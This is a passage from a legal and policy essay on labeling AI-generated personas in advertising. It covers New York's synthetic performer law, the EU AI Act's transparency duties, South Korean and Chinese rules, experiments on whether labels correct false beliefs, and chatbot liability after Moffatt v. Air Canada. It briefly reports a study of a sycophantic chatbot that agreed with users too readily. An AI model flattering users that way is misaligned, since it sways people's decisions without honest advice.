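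Supporters don't present the label as a mark of quality. Bechmann, De Gregorio and Botan led the group that drafted the advertisers' half of the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). According to its preamble, the label is meant to inform people of a file's artificial origin, not of "the trustworthiness of the content", so a labeled advertisement may be entirely false.

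### New York's synthetic performer law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on December 11, 2025, according to Plural, a service that tracks legislation. It took effect on June 9, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) added the new duty to section 396-b, a 1965 provision that already made it a crime for dealers to advertise property without making clear that they are dealers.

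The duty applies to anyone in the business of "dealing in any property or service" who produces or creates an advertisement for it. If they have actual knowledge that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer, they must conspicuously disclose this in the advertisement.

A synthetic performer is a digital figure that somebody created or modified with generative AI "or a software algorithm". The maker must intend it to give the impression of a human performer in a visual or audiovisual performance, and it must not be recognizable as any identifiable real performer. Each part of this definition affects which personas need a label:

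- The reference to a software algorithm brings in older computer graphics. Shudu, the fashion model whom Cameron-James Wilson built with 3D software, could need a label even in pictures made without AI.
- A talking cartoon bear is outside the definition because nobody intends it to pass for a human performer.
- Lil Miquela is harder to place, since her owner has said publicly that she is a robot. Her owner could argue that it no longer intends her to seem human, but she still gives what looks like a human performance.
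- A digital replica of a famous actor is outside the definition because people can recognize the actor. The law leaves performers' existing rights over their likenesses unchanged.

It is less clear who has to add the label. Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025) expects liability to rest with the advertiser or the business that commissions the advertisement. But the statute refers to a person who both deals in a product and produces or creates the advertisement. Neither Dr. Nora's brand, which sells the capsules, nor her agency, which made the video, does both. A court would probably treat the brand as having created the advertisement through its agency. The agency could be liable too, because the older part of section 396-b defines "person" to include a seller's agents and employees. An affiliate who generates a new doctor and earns commission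 might count as dealing in the capsules or as the seller's agent, but one who only reposts the clip hasn't produced or created anything.

Ignorance is no defense for an advertiser under the Endorsement Guides, but New York requires a label only if the advertiser actually knows the person is artificial. A company that hires an agency and approves a realistic video without asking whether the woman in it is real may not have to label it. Josemaria Silvestrini, who sells the drink mix that the AI-generated Amish woman Melanskia promotes, couldn't claim ignorance because he discussed his avatars with a reporter.

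New York's legislators didn't define "conspicuously" or prescribe any wording. The disclosure has to be in the advertisement, so Medvi's fine print about "actors or AI portraying doctors" at the bottom of its website would not have satisfied the law, and neither would a note on an influencer's profile page.

### What New York leaves out

The largest exemption is for audio advertisements, which legislators removed from the law's scope at the last minute, according to Loeb & Loeb. Stacey Howard, the invented customer who praised diet pills on the radio, would need no label in New York today even if a voice generator had read her lines. Her false testimonial would still be deceptive under other laws.

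Advertisers also don't need a label when AI only translates a human performer's words. A trailer for a film or video game is exempt if it uses a synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. The law doesn't apply to newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services, billboards or other media that carry an unlabeled advertisement, and it doesn't change platforms' protection under Section 230.

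New York's law doesn't cover a persona that exists only in writing, because such a persona gives no visual performance. A review can appear under an invented customer's name, and a named chatbot can recommend capsules, without a synthetic performer label. If the chat window shows a still portrait of Dr. Nora, lawyers could argue over whether a portrait is a performance and whether a customer service chat is an advertisement. A 2018 California law covers part of this gap. It prohibits using a bot to sell something with the intent to mislead the customer about its artificial identity, so the state has to prove an intent that New York's law doesn't require.

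Even if New York's law survives any federal challenge, the penalties may be too small to worry a large seller. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out that the statute doesn't specify whether a violation means an advertisement, a placement or a day. A campaign of 5,000 unlabeled advertisements could therefore be fined $1,000 if it counts as one violation, or about $25 million if each advertisement counts separately.

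The statute names no enforcement agency and doesn't expressly allow customers to sue. McDermott, in *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, expects the state attorney general or another state authority to enforce the statute.

### Telling people they are talking to a machine

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of persona and carries much larger fines. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to label deep fakes. Makers of generative tools must also mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

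The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, though one company can be both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes.

The provider is responsible for telling people they are dealing with AI. If the supplement brand had Dr. Nora's chatbot built for its website and runs it under its own name, the brand is the provider. If it uses a vendor's finished chatbot unchanged, the vendor is the provider. A company also becomes a provider if it modifies an existing system and puts it into service under its own name. The Commission gives adding new training data as an example of a modification. It is less certain whether giving a vendor's chatbot a name, a face and standing instructions counts as one.

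A notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the start of the chat will usually be enough. The European Commission doesn't accept the ambiguous word "assistant", a general statement that services on the website use AI, or a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions. It thinks periodic reminders will probably be necessary in riskier conversations, including those about health or with older people, and Dr. Nora's chats are often both. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever a customer asks.

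Providers can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the customer is dealing with AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". It isn't enough that most people have heard of chatbots, and a human profile picture makes the exception harder to use. A company also can't avoid the notice just by having an employee available to review replies. The employee must actually review the AI's drafts and send them as the customer's main contact.

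The Commission also requires AI agents, which can send messages or make purchases on someone's behalf, to disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. For a persona that contacts shoppers on social media, the second disclosure may be more useful, because the shopper learns that a seller is behind the message.

### Whether an invented person is a deep fake

The Act's definition of a deep fake covers pictures, sound and video that AI has made or altered. The content must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and give a false impression of being authentic or truthful. An altered video of a real professor clearly meets this definition, but on a literal reading Dr. Nora might not, because she resembles no particular person.

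The European Commission interprets the definition as covering the persona. In its reading, the content need only resemble someone who exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", and realistic AI-generated avatars and personas count as "persons". According to the European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the final guidelines expanded the draft's scope to cover subjects that could plausibly exist.

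This interpretation serves the purpose of the law, since a viewer can't tell whether a convincing doctor is copied from a real person or invented. But it strains the text, because the word "existing" would then exclude little more than dragons and flying humans. An operator facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it in court. A regulator could reply that Dr. Nora resembles existing human beings in general, or that the video falsely shows a real product in use. The Commission's list of deep fakes includes a generated image of a product that can mislead people about its appearance, characteristics or use.

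Deployers have to disclose even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. They have to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, including children and older people, who may be easier to fool. In the Commission's examples, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff is a deep fake, but talking mice that argue about cheese in an advertisement are not.

The Act allows a less intrusive disclosure for deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Advertisements can occasionally qualify, but the Commission excludes videos in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product, if the video only demonstrates what the product does. It also excludes teleshopping videos in which simulated consumers use a product.

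### Who has to label a deep fake in Europe

The deployer has to label the deep fake, and the deployer may not be the company selling the product. In the European Commission's view, a firm isn't a deployer if it merely commissions an advertisement and doesn't decide or control whether and how the agency uses AI. The Danish companies that blamed outside agencies for their invented customers might therefore have had no labeling duty under Article 50. Under the EU's unfair commercial practices rules, they would still have been responsible for misleading customers. A brand that asks its agency for an AI-generated customer and approves the face would find it much harder to deny that it controlled the use of AI.

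Independent creators can't avoid the duty by calling their accounts personal. People who regularly earn money from an activity are acting professionally, so an affiliate who earns commission from videos of AI-generated doctors is a deployer. The duty also applies to creators outside the EU who direct their videos to people there, which the European Commission says includes posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet. Platforms that only carry other people's deep fakes aren't deployers, though they may have duties under the Digital Services Act.

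An invented customer who exists only in writing also mostly falls outside this duty. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* notes that AI-generated text can't be a deep fake under the Act. A separate rule covers published text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but the Commission excludes ordinary advertising copy unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Even then, the advertiser needs no label if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The EU does cover synthetic voices, so a radio testimonial that needs no label in New York could need a spoken disclosure in Europe.

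### The dates and the labeling code

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of rules for high-risk AI the most consequential change. The duties to identify chatbots and label deep fakes weren't delayed and have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave makers of generative tools already on the market before that date until December 2 to start marking their output, and that deadline has passed.

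Deployers don't have to label deep fakes they generated before August 2. A brand could keep running a Dr. Nora video from July without an Article 50 label, and if it claimed that a newer video was also made before August 2, a regulator might have difficulty disproving it.

Companies can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* to show that they comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to an overview page for the code. Signatories label images and video with an icon whose main element is the letters "AI", or with an equivalent, and can add whether AI generated the content or only modified it. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that the code suggests placing the label in the top right corner, and that a video's label must reappear after advertising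 breaks. Audio-only content needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning or another recognizable sound.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, so a supplement seller with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to the national authority.

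### South Korea and China

South Korea deals with invented endorsers more directly than New York or the EU. According to PBS's *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads*, officials were responding to a surge of fabricated experts and deepfake celebrities promoting weight-loss pills, cosmetics and illegal gambling sites.

On June 1, 2026, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) added AI-generated "virtual persons" to the kinds of endorser in its advertising guidelines, alongside consumers, celebrities, experts and organizations. According to Chambers' *KFTC Amends Regulations and Guidelines on AI-Related Advertising* (2026), by lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko, words such as "Virtual Person" must appear close to the figure in a photograph or video for as long as it is visible. A blog post must include the disclosure in its title or at the beginning. These rules are much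 more specific than a requirement to disclose "conspicuously".

The KFTC also regulates what a labeled persona may claim. Kim (2026) reports in *Don't Be Fooled by AI Doctors... Ads Must Now Label 'Virtual Figures'* that a labeled advertisement can still be misleading if it falsely presents an endorsement as based on real use. *AI Virtual Personas in Advertising* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the Korean law firm BKL, gives "I tried it myself" as an example of a risky line. Dr. Nora's story about her knees would therefore remain a problem even if "Virtual Person" were printed beside her for the entire video.

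South Korea has gone further for cosmetics. ChemRadar's *South Korea Amends the Cosmetics Act to Prohibit Misleading Advertisements* (2026) describes an amendment of May 26 that bans AI-generated people from cosmetics advertising if they could mislead consumers into thinking that doctors, pharmacists, professors or other experts recommend or use the product. The amendment makes false expertise the offense, which is closer to the harm than a missing label, though a seller might argue that a clear label prevents the misunderstanding.

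In March 2026, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) set up a team to monitor advertising. By contrast, the US International Trade Administration reports that officials will generally hold off on investigations and fines under the country's broader AI Basic Act for at least a year, except where serious social harm has occurred.

China requires labels on AI-generated content generally, not only on endorsements. BKL describes a visible label for the audience and a hidden one in the file's metadata that records information such as the service provider and the time of creation. The hidden label could help establish who is responsible. An investigator who found an anonymous AI-generated doctor could identify the tool that produced her and ask its provider for the customer's details, unless someone had removed the metadata.

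The three systems with the clearest rules for invented people in advertising differ in who must act and what sets off the duty.

| | New York | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a label is required | A synthetic performer appears in an advertisement | A generated person would falsely seem authentic | A virtual person endorses a product |
| Who must label | The seller that produces the advertisement, if it has actual knowledge | Whoever uses the AI system professionally and controls that use | The advertiser |
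| Invented customer who appears only in text | No label | Usually no label | Label at the beginning of the post |

### Labeling only where silence would mislead

The United Kingdom has no comparable general requirement. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the British advertising codes, applies the same rules to an advertisement however it was made. It advises advertisers to consider whether people would be misled if they weren't told that AI was used, and whether telling them would correct the false impression. Sometimes telling them wouldn't be enough, and the advertiser has to change the claim or withdraw the advertisement.

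American trade groups favor a similar approach. The 4A's, which represents advertising agencies, opposed a related New York bill that also covered synthetic voices. It warned of uncertainty about compliance and burdens on brands and their agencies in *NY Legislature Passes the Nation’s First Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill*. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association for online advertising, published a framework in January 2026 that recommends disclosure when AI affects authenticity, identity or representation in ways that could mislead people.

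These groups would bear the cost of a general rule, but some of their concerns are reasonable. New York's definition could cover a generated spectator in a stadium crowd who endorses nothing, or a real model edited beyond recognition. Viewers would learn very little about the product or the seller from a label on either advertisement.

The choice between general and selective labeling makes no difference for most of the documented personas. Medvi's invented physicians and the Danish companies' invented customers misled people about who was recommending the product, so even a selective rule would require the sellers to correct that impression, and a label alone might not be enough. The trade groups can't use these cases to show that general labels are unnecessary, because the sellers were already breaking or testing rules against deception. Supporters of general labels also can't assume that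 people willing to invent a doctor would add an honest label.

Selective labeling leaves the advertiser to decide, before publication, whether viewers would mind that a realistic face is fake. The advertiser benefits from the face, so it has a reason to decide that they wouldn't, and it may have no research on the question. A general rule removes that decision and gives an agency with many clients one instruction to follow. It also avoids long arguments about whether the omission was material when a few words could have fixed the advertisement.

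South Korea's rule is a sensible compromise because it requires a label when an artificial person vouches for a product, even if a regulator can't prove that anyone was misled. The accounting software presenter would need a label in New York and, on the Commission's reading, in the EU. In South Korea she probably wouldn't need one if viewers understood that she was only speaking for the company. If she added that the program had saved her own business hours of work every week, she would need a label there too, and the claim would be false even with the label.

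## Whether a label undoes the deception

People who hold advertisers responsible for every claim and people who want audiences told about AI would object to most of the same advertisements, but they disagree about one with an honest label and a false story. Suppose the supplement brand prints "AI-generated" beside Dr. Nora, the invented physician who sells its joint capsules, and she still says they cured her knees. Whether the advertisement deceives anyone then depends partly on the legal effect of a disclosure and partly on how people react to labels, which researchers have tested.

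### NAD's argument

Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, argued against relying on labels on June 9, 2026, the day New York's synthetic performer law took effect. Protzmann is an attorney at the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body. The piece is commentary, not a ruling on a particular advertisement. Its argument has four steps:

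1. An advertiser is responsible for what its advertisement claims about a product, even if a synthetic performer delivers the claim.
2. A claim of personal experience has to rest on a real experience, and a synthetic performer has had none.
3. A disclosure can clarify a claim, but it can't contradict the claim's main message.
4. If the main message is that a real person is recommending the product, "AI-generated" contradicts it and leaves an untrue claim in the advertisement.

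Protzmann gives the example of a virtual influencer who says "I am human" next to an AI label. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), an NAD vice president says that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product".

The last step is the weakest because it depends on the overall impression viewers take from the advertisement. If viewers notice, understand and believe the label, they no longer think that a woman named Nora has recovered from joint pain. If practically everyone reacted that way, the false sentence might not deceive anybody.

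It is still a sensible rule for advertisers. Misleading a significant minority is enough for deception, so a label that works on most people may not be enough. The brand also has no good reason to keep the sentence, because the story about her knees will help sell capsules only if viewers believe it, in which case the label has failed.

Lawyers in private practice reach similar conclusions with less certainty. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) describes a hypothetical video that looks like an ordinary TikTok post, in which someone driving talks into a phone about using a product. Small print at the bottom discloses that the video was made with AI. Viewers may still believe that a real customer had the experience, and the firm wouldn't be surprised if the FTC agreed. The firm knows of no case that directly addresses this situation, and its closest analogy is an FTC settlement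 with an electronics manufacturer and a media company, whose hosts described their experience with a product they had never used. Those hosts were real people, so knowing who was speaking didn't tell the audience that the experience was made up.

### Four lines for Dr. Nora

NAD's argument is much stronger for some claims than for others. Suppose the brand keeps a clear "AI-generated" label on screen throughout the video and considers four lines for Dr. Nora to say.

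If an AI-generated persona says "I am a doctor", a label disclosing that she is AI-generated tells viewers that no camera filmed her, but not that she has no medical degree. Viewers might reasonably assume that a real physician is appearing through an avatar. The brand could add "fictional character, not a physician", which would be accurate but would contradict what she says. It has to cut the line, and probably her title and white coat too.

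**"It cured my pain."** A viewer who accepts that Dr. Nora is artificial may still assume that the script retells a real customer's story. InfoLawGroup is slightly more permissive than NAD here, since it would allow a message that implies experience if a disclosure directly accompanies the message and is consistent with it. Without a real customer, such a disclosure is hard to think of, and no label can fix the claim. If there is a real customer, Dr. Nora could say "a customer told us her pain went away", but the brand would need evidence that the capsules work and that the customer's result is typical.

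**"Users report less pain."** This line describes users rather than Dr. Nora, so even though she doesn't exist, it is true if users reported less pain and the brand collected their reports fairly. The line also implies that the capsules relieve pain, which requires scientific evidence. If the brand has both fair reports and that evidence, the label can correct the remaining false impression, that a human presenter is passing the information on. Otherwise, the line is as misleading from a labeled presenter as it would be from a human.

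A laboratory can check the claim "It contains 500 mg." A label disclosing that the persona is AI-generated may be legally necessary, but it doesn't affect whether that claim is true. The persona's white coat is still a problem, because it can make a fact about the dose look like a doctor's advice about how much to take.

The brand can't avoid these problems by removing the words, because a video of Dr. Nora limping, swallowing a capsule and then running upstairs makes much the same claim as "it cured my pain". Loeb & Loeb points to NAD's mascara cases, in which NAD treated a model's eyelashes as evidence of what the product could do and therefore scrutinized lash inserts. The firm concludes that an AI disclaimer doesn't permit an advertiser to show results customers can't generally expect.

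### The case for treating her as fiction

On one view, a label makes Dr. Nora a character like those in other advertisements, so NAD is wrong to treat her lines as testimony. Nobody thinks a cartoon tiger has eaten the cereal it recommends. Actors have always played satisfied customers, and few viewers believe that a woman praising a detergent lives in the house shown or does the laundry there.

*You Might Be a Winner*, by the law firm Verrill, took the idea further. It argued that under the older Endorsement Guides, a virtual influencer's posts "maybe" escaped the disclosure requirements because she is not an individual and can't have opinions or experiences. The FTC's broader 2023 definition of an endorser ruled out that exemption, but the reasoning still applies to characters that everyone knows are invented. The National Law Review warns that a virtual influencer should not say "I love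 this coffee!" That is good advice for a persona who passes for human, but it seems excessive for an obviously fictional character such as a talking coffee cup.

Some research suggests that audiences discount what an artificial character claims to have felt. In *Making Sense?*, Zhou, Yan and Jiang (2023) studied how consumers respond when virtual influencers describe sensory experiences. According to a later review, *Authenticity across human and synthetic influencers*, people may accept that a virtual influencer can see and hear but doubt what she says about touch, smell or taste, which can make them less willing to buy. They would presumably also doubt her claims about physical pain, such as sore knees.

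Audiences of openly virtual characters do discuss the characters' artificiality. Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan (2026), in *Real Talk, Virtual Faces*, compared 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers, including Lil Miquela, and three human ones with similar followings. Software classified 18.4% of the comments on the virtual influencers as about artificial identity, against 0.5% for the human ones. However, people who comment aren't a random sample of viewers, and a comment about artificiality may come from someone who is still unsure whether the influencer is real.

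The comparison with actors works only if the audience isn't supposed to treat the performance as proof. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), which Loeb & Loeb also discuss. A television commercial appeared to show shaving cream softening sandpaper until a razor could shave it clean, but the advertiser had used a mock-up of plexiglass and sand. The Court found this deceptive. It accepted the use of mashed potatoes in place of ice cream, which would melt under the studio lights, because the advertiser isn't presenting the potatoes as proof of how good the ice cream is.

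An actor in a kitchen is usually like the potatoes, while Dr. Nora's recovery is more like the sandpaper, because the brand offers it as a reason to believe in the capsules. The case also supports the argument for labels, since the advertiser's fault was failing to disclose the mock-up. A company may simulate a real test if it tells viewers. But Dr. Nora's recovery doesn't simulate a real event. If the brand used her to re-enact a real customer's recovery and labeled the video as such, the comparison with a dramatized commercial would be much fairer.

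Besides any label, a dramatized commercial has a set, lighting and scripted-sounding lines that help viewers recognize that it is staged. A seller who makes an avatar talk into a phone in a parked car removes those signs and leaves viewers with only a small label.

### Do people notice and understand the label?

Labels usually have a good chance of working in experiments, because participants are paid to concentrate and have little else to look at. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 94.6% of the participants who were told that an AI had written a message believed the label. *Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026) found that a disclosure helped young adults recognize AI-generated influencers. These results show that people can understand a label once they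 have seen it, but don't establish that they will see it while scrolling.

Without a label, many people can't tell an AI presenter from a human one. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, older adults who watched health videos couldn't do so reliably. Some didn't mind. One said, "I just care if it makes sense, doesn't matter if it's AI or not." That attitude is reasonable when people can check a claim against their own knowledge, but it doesn't help when they have to take the speaker's word for it.

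The label "AI-generated" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI wrote the script, retouched a real woman's face, animated a real customer or invented everything. The difference matters a great deal in a testimonial. A more exact label, such as "This person does not exist", would help viewers more, but it would make the contradiction with "it cured my pain" obvious.

### Trust, clicks and purchases

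Labels often make advertising less effective. The largest test is *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, a randomized field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. Disclosing that an influencer was AI reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video, especially when the influencer looked very realistic. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people reacted badly because the disclosure violated their expectations. The pattern reversed among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before, who engaged more with realistic characters that carried a disclosure than with less humanlike ones. The effect of labels may weaken as AI personas become familiar.

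The label's design also matters. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) reports two online experiments with 245 and 429 American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram. Participants found a virtual influencer with a prominent disclosure less credible than one with a subtle disclosure or a human influencer. Lower credibility was associated with a worse opinion of the brand and less intention to buy. The results can't be applied directly to older supplement buyers, but they show why a seller would prefer a label that few people notice.

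Other studies of AI in advertising and video have found mixed results. Bui's *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure* found that disclosure reduced purchase intentions by making an advertisement less credible. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* found that labels made videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change people's trust in the videos or their intention to share them.

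To find out whether a label corrects a false claim, researchers have to measure whether people still believe the claim. A fall in clicks isn't enough evidence, since some people may skip even an honest advertisement because they dislike AI, and those who keep watching a dishonest one may still believe everything it says.

### Whether a label corrects a false belief

The best evidence in favor of labels is in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some labeled and some not. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by a small amount, 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that disclosed the AI and also warned that the image could mislead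 people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

All of the images were misleading, so the experiments couldn't show what labels do to honest posts. The experiments also concerned news and public figures, not products. Still, every label tested made people more skeptical, which is evidence that labels are of some use.

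In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested how much people still believe deepfake videos after a warning. In one of their three experiments, 275 Americans answered questions about a fictional official who appeared to admit taking a bribe. They rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero meaning "impossible to say".

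| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Video with the confession made inaudible | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, with a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, with a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence, judging by these averages. People who knew the confession was fake should have ended up near the first group, but they didn't. Even participants who said they believed the warning still relied on the video. The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each, but a simpler experiment with 175 people also found that the warned group rated the official as guiltier than the control group did.

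Another of the experiments is closer to advertising. Clark and Lewandowsky showed 223 people in Britain a video of "Amelia Palmer", a fictional vegan influencer who confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. When asked whether it had happened, viewers of a real recording with no warning gave an average rating of 2.00. Viewers of an AI-generated version with a warning averaged 1.04, so they still leaned toward believing it.

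Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an important limitation of these experiments. The official and the influencer were fictional, so participants may have treated the fake confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. Somebody deciding whether to spend money on capsules might be more careful.

The closest parallel to a fake testimonial is an experiment with a fake witness. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a video of an AI-generated woman claiming that she had seen a local politician driving the car. Like Dr. Nora, she tried to persuade people by describing an experience she never had. Before watching, half of the viewers read that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely to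 be false.

The warning substantially reduced how guilty viewers thought the politician was, accounting for about 13% of the variation after allowing for the witness's accent, which the researchers also varied. But warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video. The warning had about twice as much effect on whether viewers thought the video was fake (27% of the variation), so some people seem to have accepted that the witness was fake without fully disregarding her evidence. An ordinary "AI-generated" label would probably do less than this warning, because it doesn't warn people that the content is likely to be false.

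Gallegos and colleagues found that a label may not make a message less persuasive. In their study, 1,601 Americans rated their support for policies such as paying college athletes before and after reading a short AI-written argument. The arguments shifted support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an "expert AI model" had written the argument changed that shift by only 0.11 points compared with no label, and the results ruled out the label reducing it by more than about two points.

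The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so this result doesn't mean that people fell for falsehoods, and an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Calling the AI an expert may also have offset any distrust. Readers could judge the messages without relying on the author's experience, so the study is more relevant to a claim like "users report less pain" than to "it cured my pain". An AI label gives customers little reason to suspect that a brand has made up its user reports.

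Labels can also mislead people about other content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also reduced belief in true claims with labeled AI images and increased belief in false claims with human-made images. If shoppers react the same way, labeling will make an honest AI presenter somewhat less credible and a real person who is paid to lie somewhat more credible. An unlabeled AI-generated doctor could also gain credibility if viewers take the missing label as a sign that she is real.

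Labels may have even less effect in a chat window. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that agreed with users too readily, in an experiment with 2,610 people. A basic AI label had no detectable effect compared with no label. Stronger warnings about the chatbot's flattery or its effects slightly reduced trust in it, but they had limited effect on whether its advice swayed people and didn't make people feel less understood or cared for. A customer who knows that the Dr. Nora chatbot is AI could therefore still find it sympathetic and follow its recommendations.

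None of these experiments tested the exact case in dispute, a labeled AI customer who falsely claims that a product worked. *Artificial influencers, artificial designs* (2025), a review of 157 experiments on virtual influencers, also questions how closely such studies resemble real social media use. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a label reliably stops a false story from misleading people, but too limited to estimate how many buyers a labeled Dr. Nora would mislead.

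### "Artificial" and "paid" are different disclosures

A label can disclose that the speaker is artificial or that somebody is paying for the message. Neither fact implies the other, because a hobbyist can post an AI character for fun and a real dermatologist can take money from a skincare brand.

A payment label reveals little about the speaker, as Lil Miquela's Instagram posts show. The Advertising Research Foundation's *When Virtual Influencers Disclose Sponsorships* (2025) summarizes an analysis of more than 48,000 comments on her posts. Users often seemed confused about whether she was human, and the underlying study, *Sponsorship disclosure in virtual influencer marketing* (2025), found this confusion whether or not a post disclosed a sponsor. Comments on sponsored posts were more positive. But in an experiment with 159 people, posts without sponsorship produced more engagement and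 a stronger sense of a personal relationship with the character.

Lim and Zhang (2022), in *Examining the Impact of Source-product Congruence and Sponsorship Disclosure*, found that a payment label led people to see more commercial motives in an influencer's post but didn't make the advertising less effective. *Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers* (2025) found that humanlike virtual influencers produced more trust and purchase intention than anime-style ones only when the post didn't disclose a sponsor. Neither study compared a payment label with an AI label on the same false testimonial, so they can't show which would protect buyers better.

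What each label could correct is easier to work out from what it discloses.

| What a viewer may wrongly believe | "AI-generated" | "Paid partnership" |
|---|---|---|
| A real woman is speaking | Corrects it, if the viewer notices | No effect |
| She is a doctor | Doesn't correct it, since a real doctor could use an avatar | No effect, since brands pay real doctors |
| The capsules cured her pain | Weakens it, but the viewer may assume a real customer's story | No effect, since a paid endorser can be a real user |
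| The capsules relieve joint pain | No effect | No effect, though the viewer may be more skeptical |
| She is independent of the seller | No effect, since independent creators also use AI | Reveals the payment, but suggests that she is a separate party |

The brand could correct more by stating both facts in one sentence, such as "Nora is an AI-generated character created by the maker of these capsules". Viewers would learn that she is artificial and that the seller controls what she says. This would suit a presenter who describes the dose and the ingredients, but it wouldn't disclose that an affiliate who reposted the video earns a commission.

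## Who answers when a persona writes its own replies

A brand knows what its persona will say in a video and can word the label accordingly, but it doesn't know what the persona will say in a chat. When a customer asks Dr. Nora whether the joint capsules are safe with a blood thinner, a language model writes the answer, and the customer reads it before anyone at the brand does.

This gives the brand a better defense than it had for the video. Nobody at the company wrote the answer, approved it or wanted it to be false. The model may answer the same question correctly for one customer and wrongly for the next, so the company couldn't have found and deleted the bad sentence beforehand. The company also warned customers that the chat can make mistakes and told them to check anything important, so a customer who relied on the answer took a known risk. And if companies have to pay for every wrong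 answer, the careful ones may close their chat windows and leave customers waiting on the phone. The FTC's draft policy on AI accuracy lends the defense some support because it allows for real technical limits.

But most of this reasoning would also excuse a company for what its sales staff say. A store manager doesn't write what a clerk tells a customer and can't predict it exactly, but the store is still generally responsible for what the clerk says about the goods. A company that replaces the clerk with software must explain why it should be responsible for less, and in the best-known case on the subject, an airline failed to do so.

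### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which said the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip.

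Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights both ways and applied for the reduced rate within a week. In February 2023, after months of emails, they sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline says it offered a $200 goodwill coupon. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

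In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided mostly in Moffatt's favor. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was only part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an agent, because companies normally answer for what their agents tell customers.

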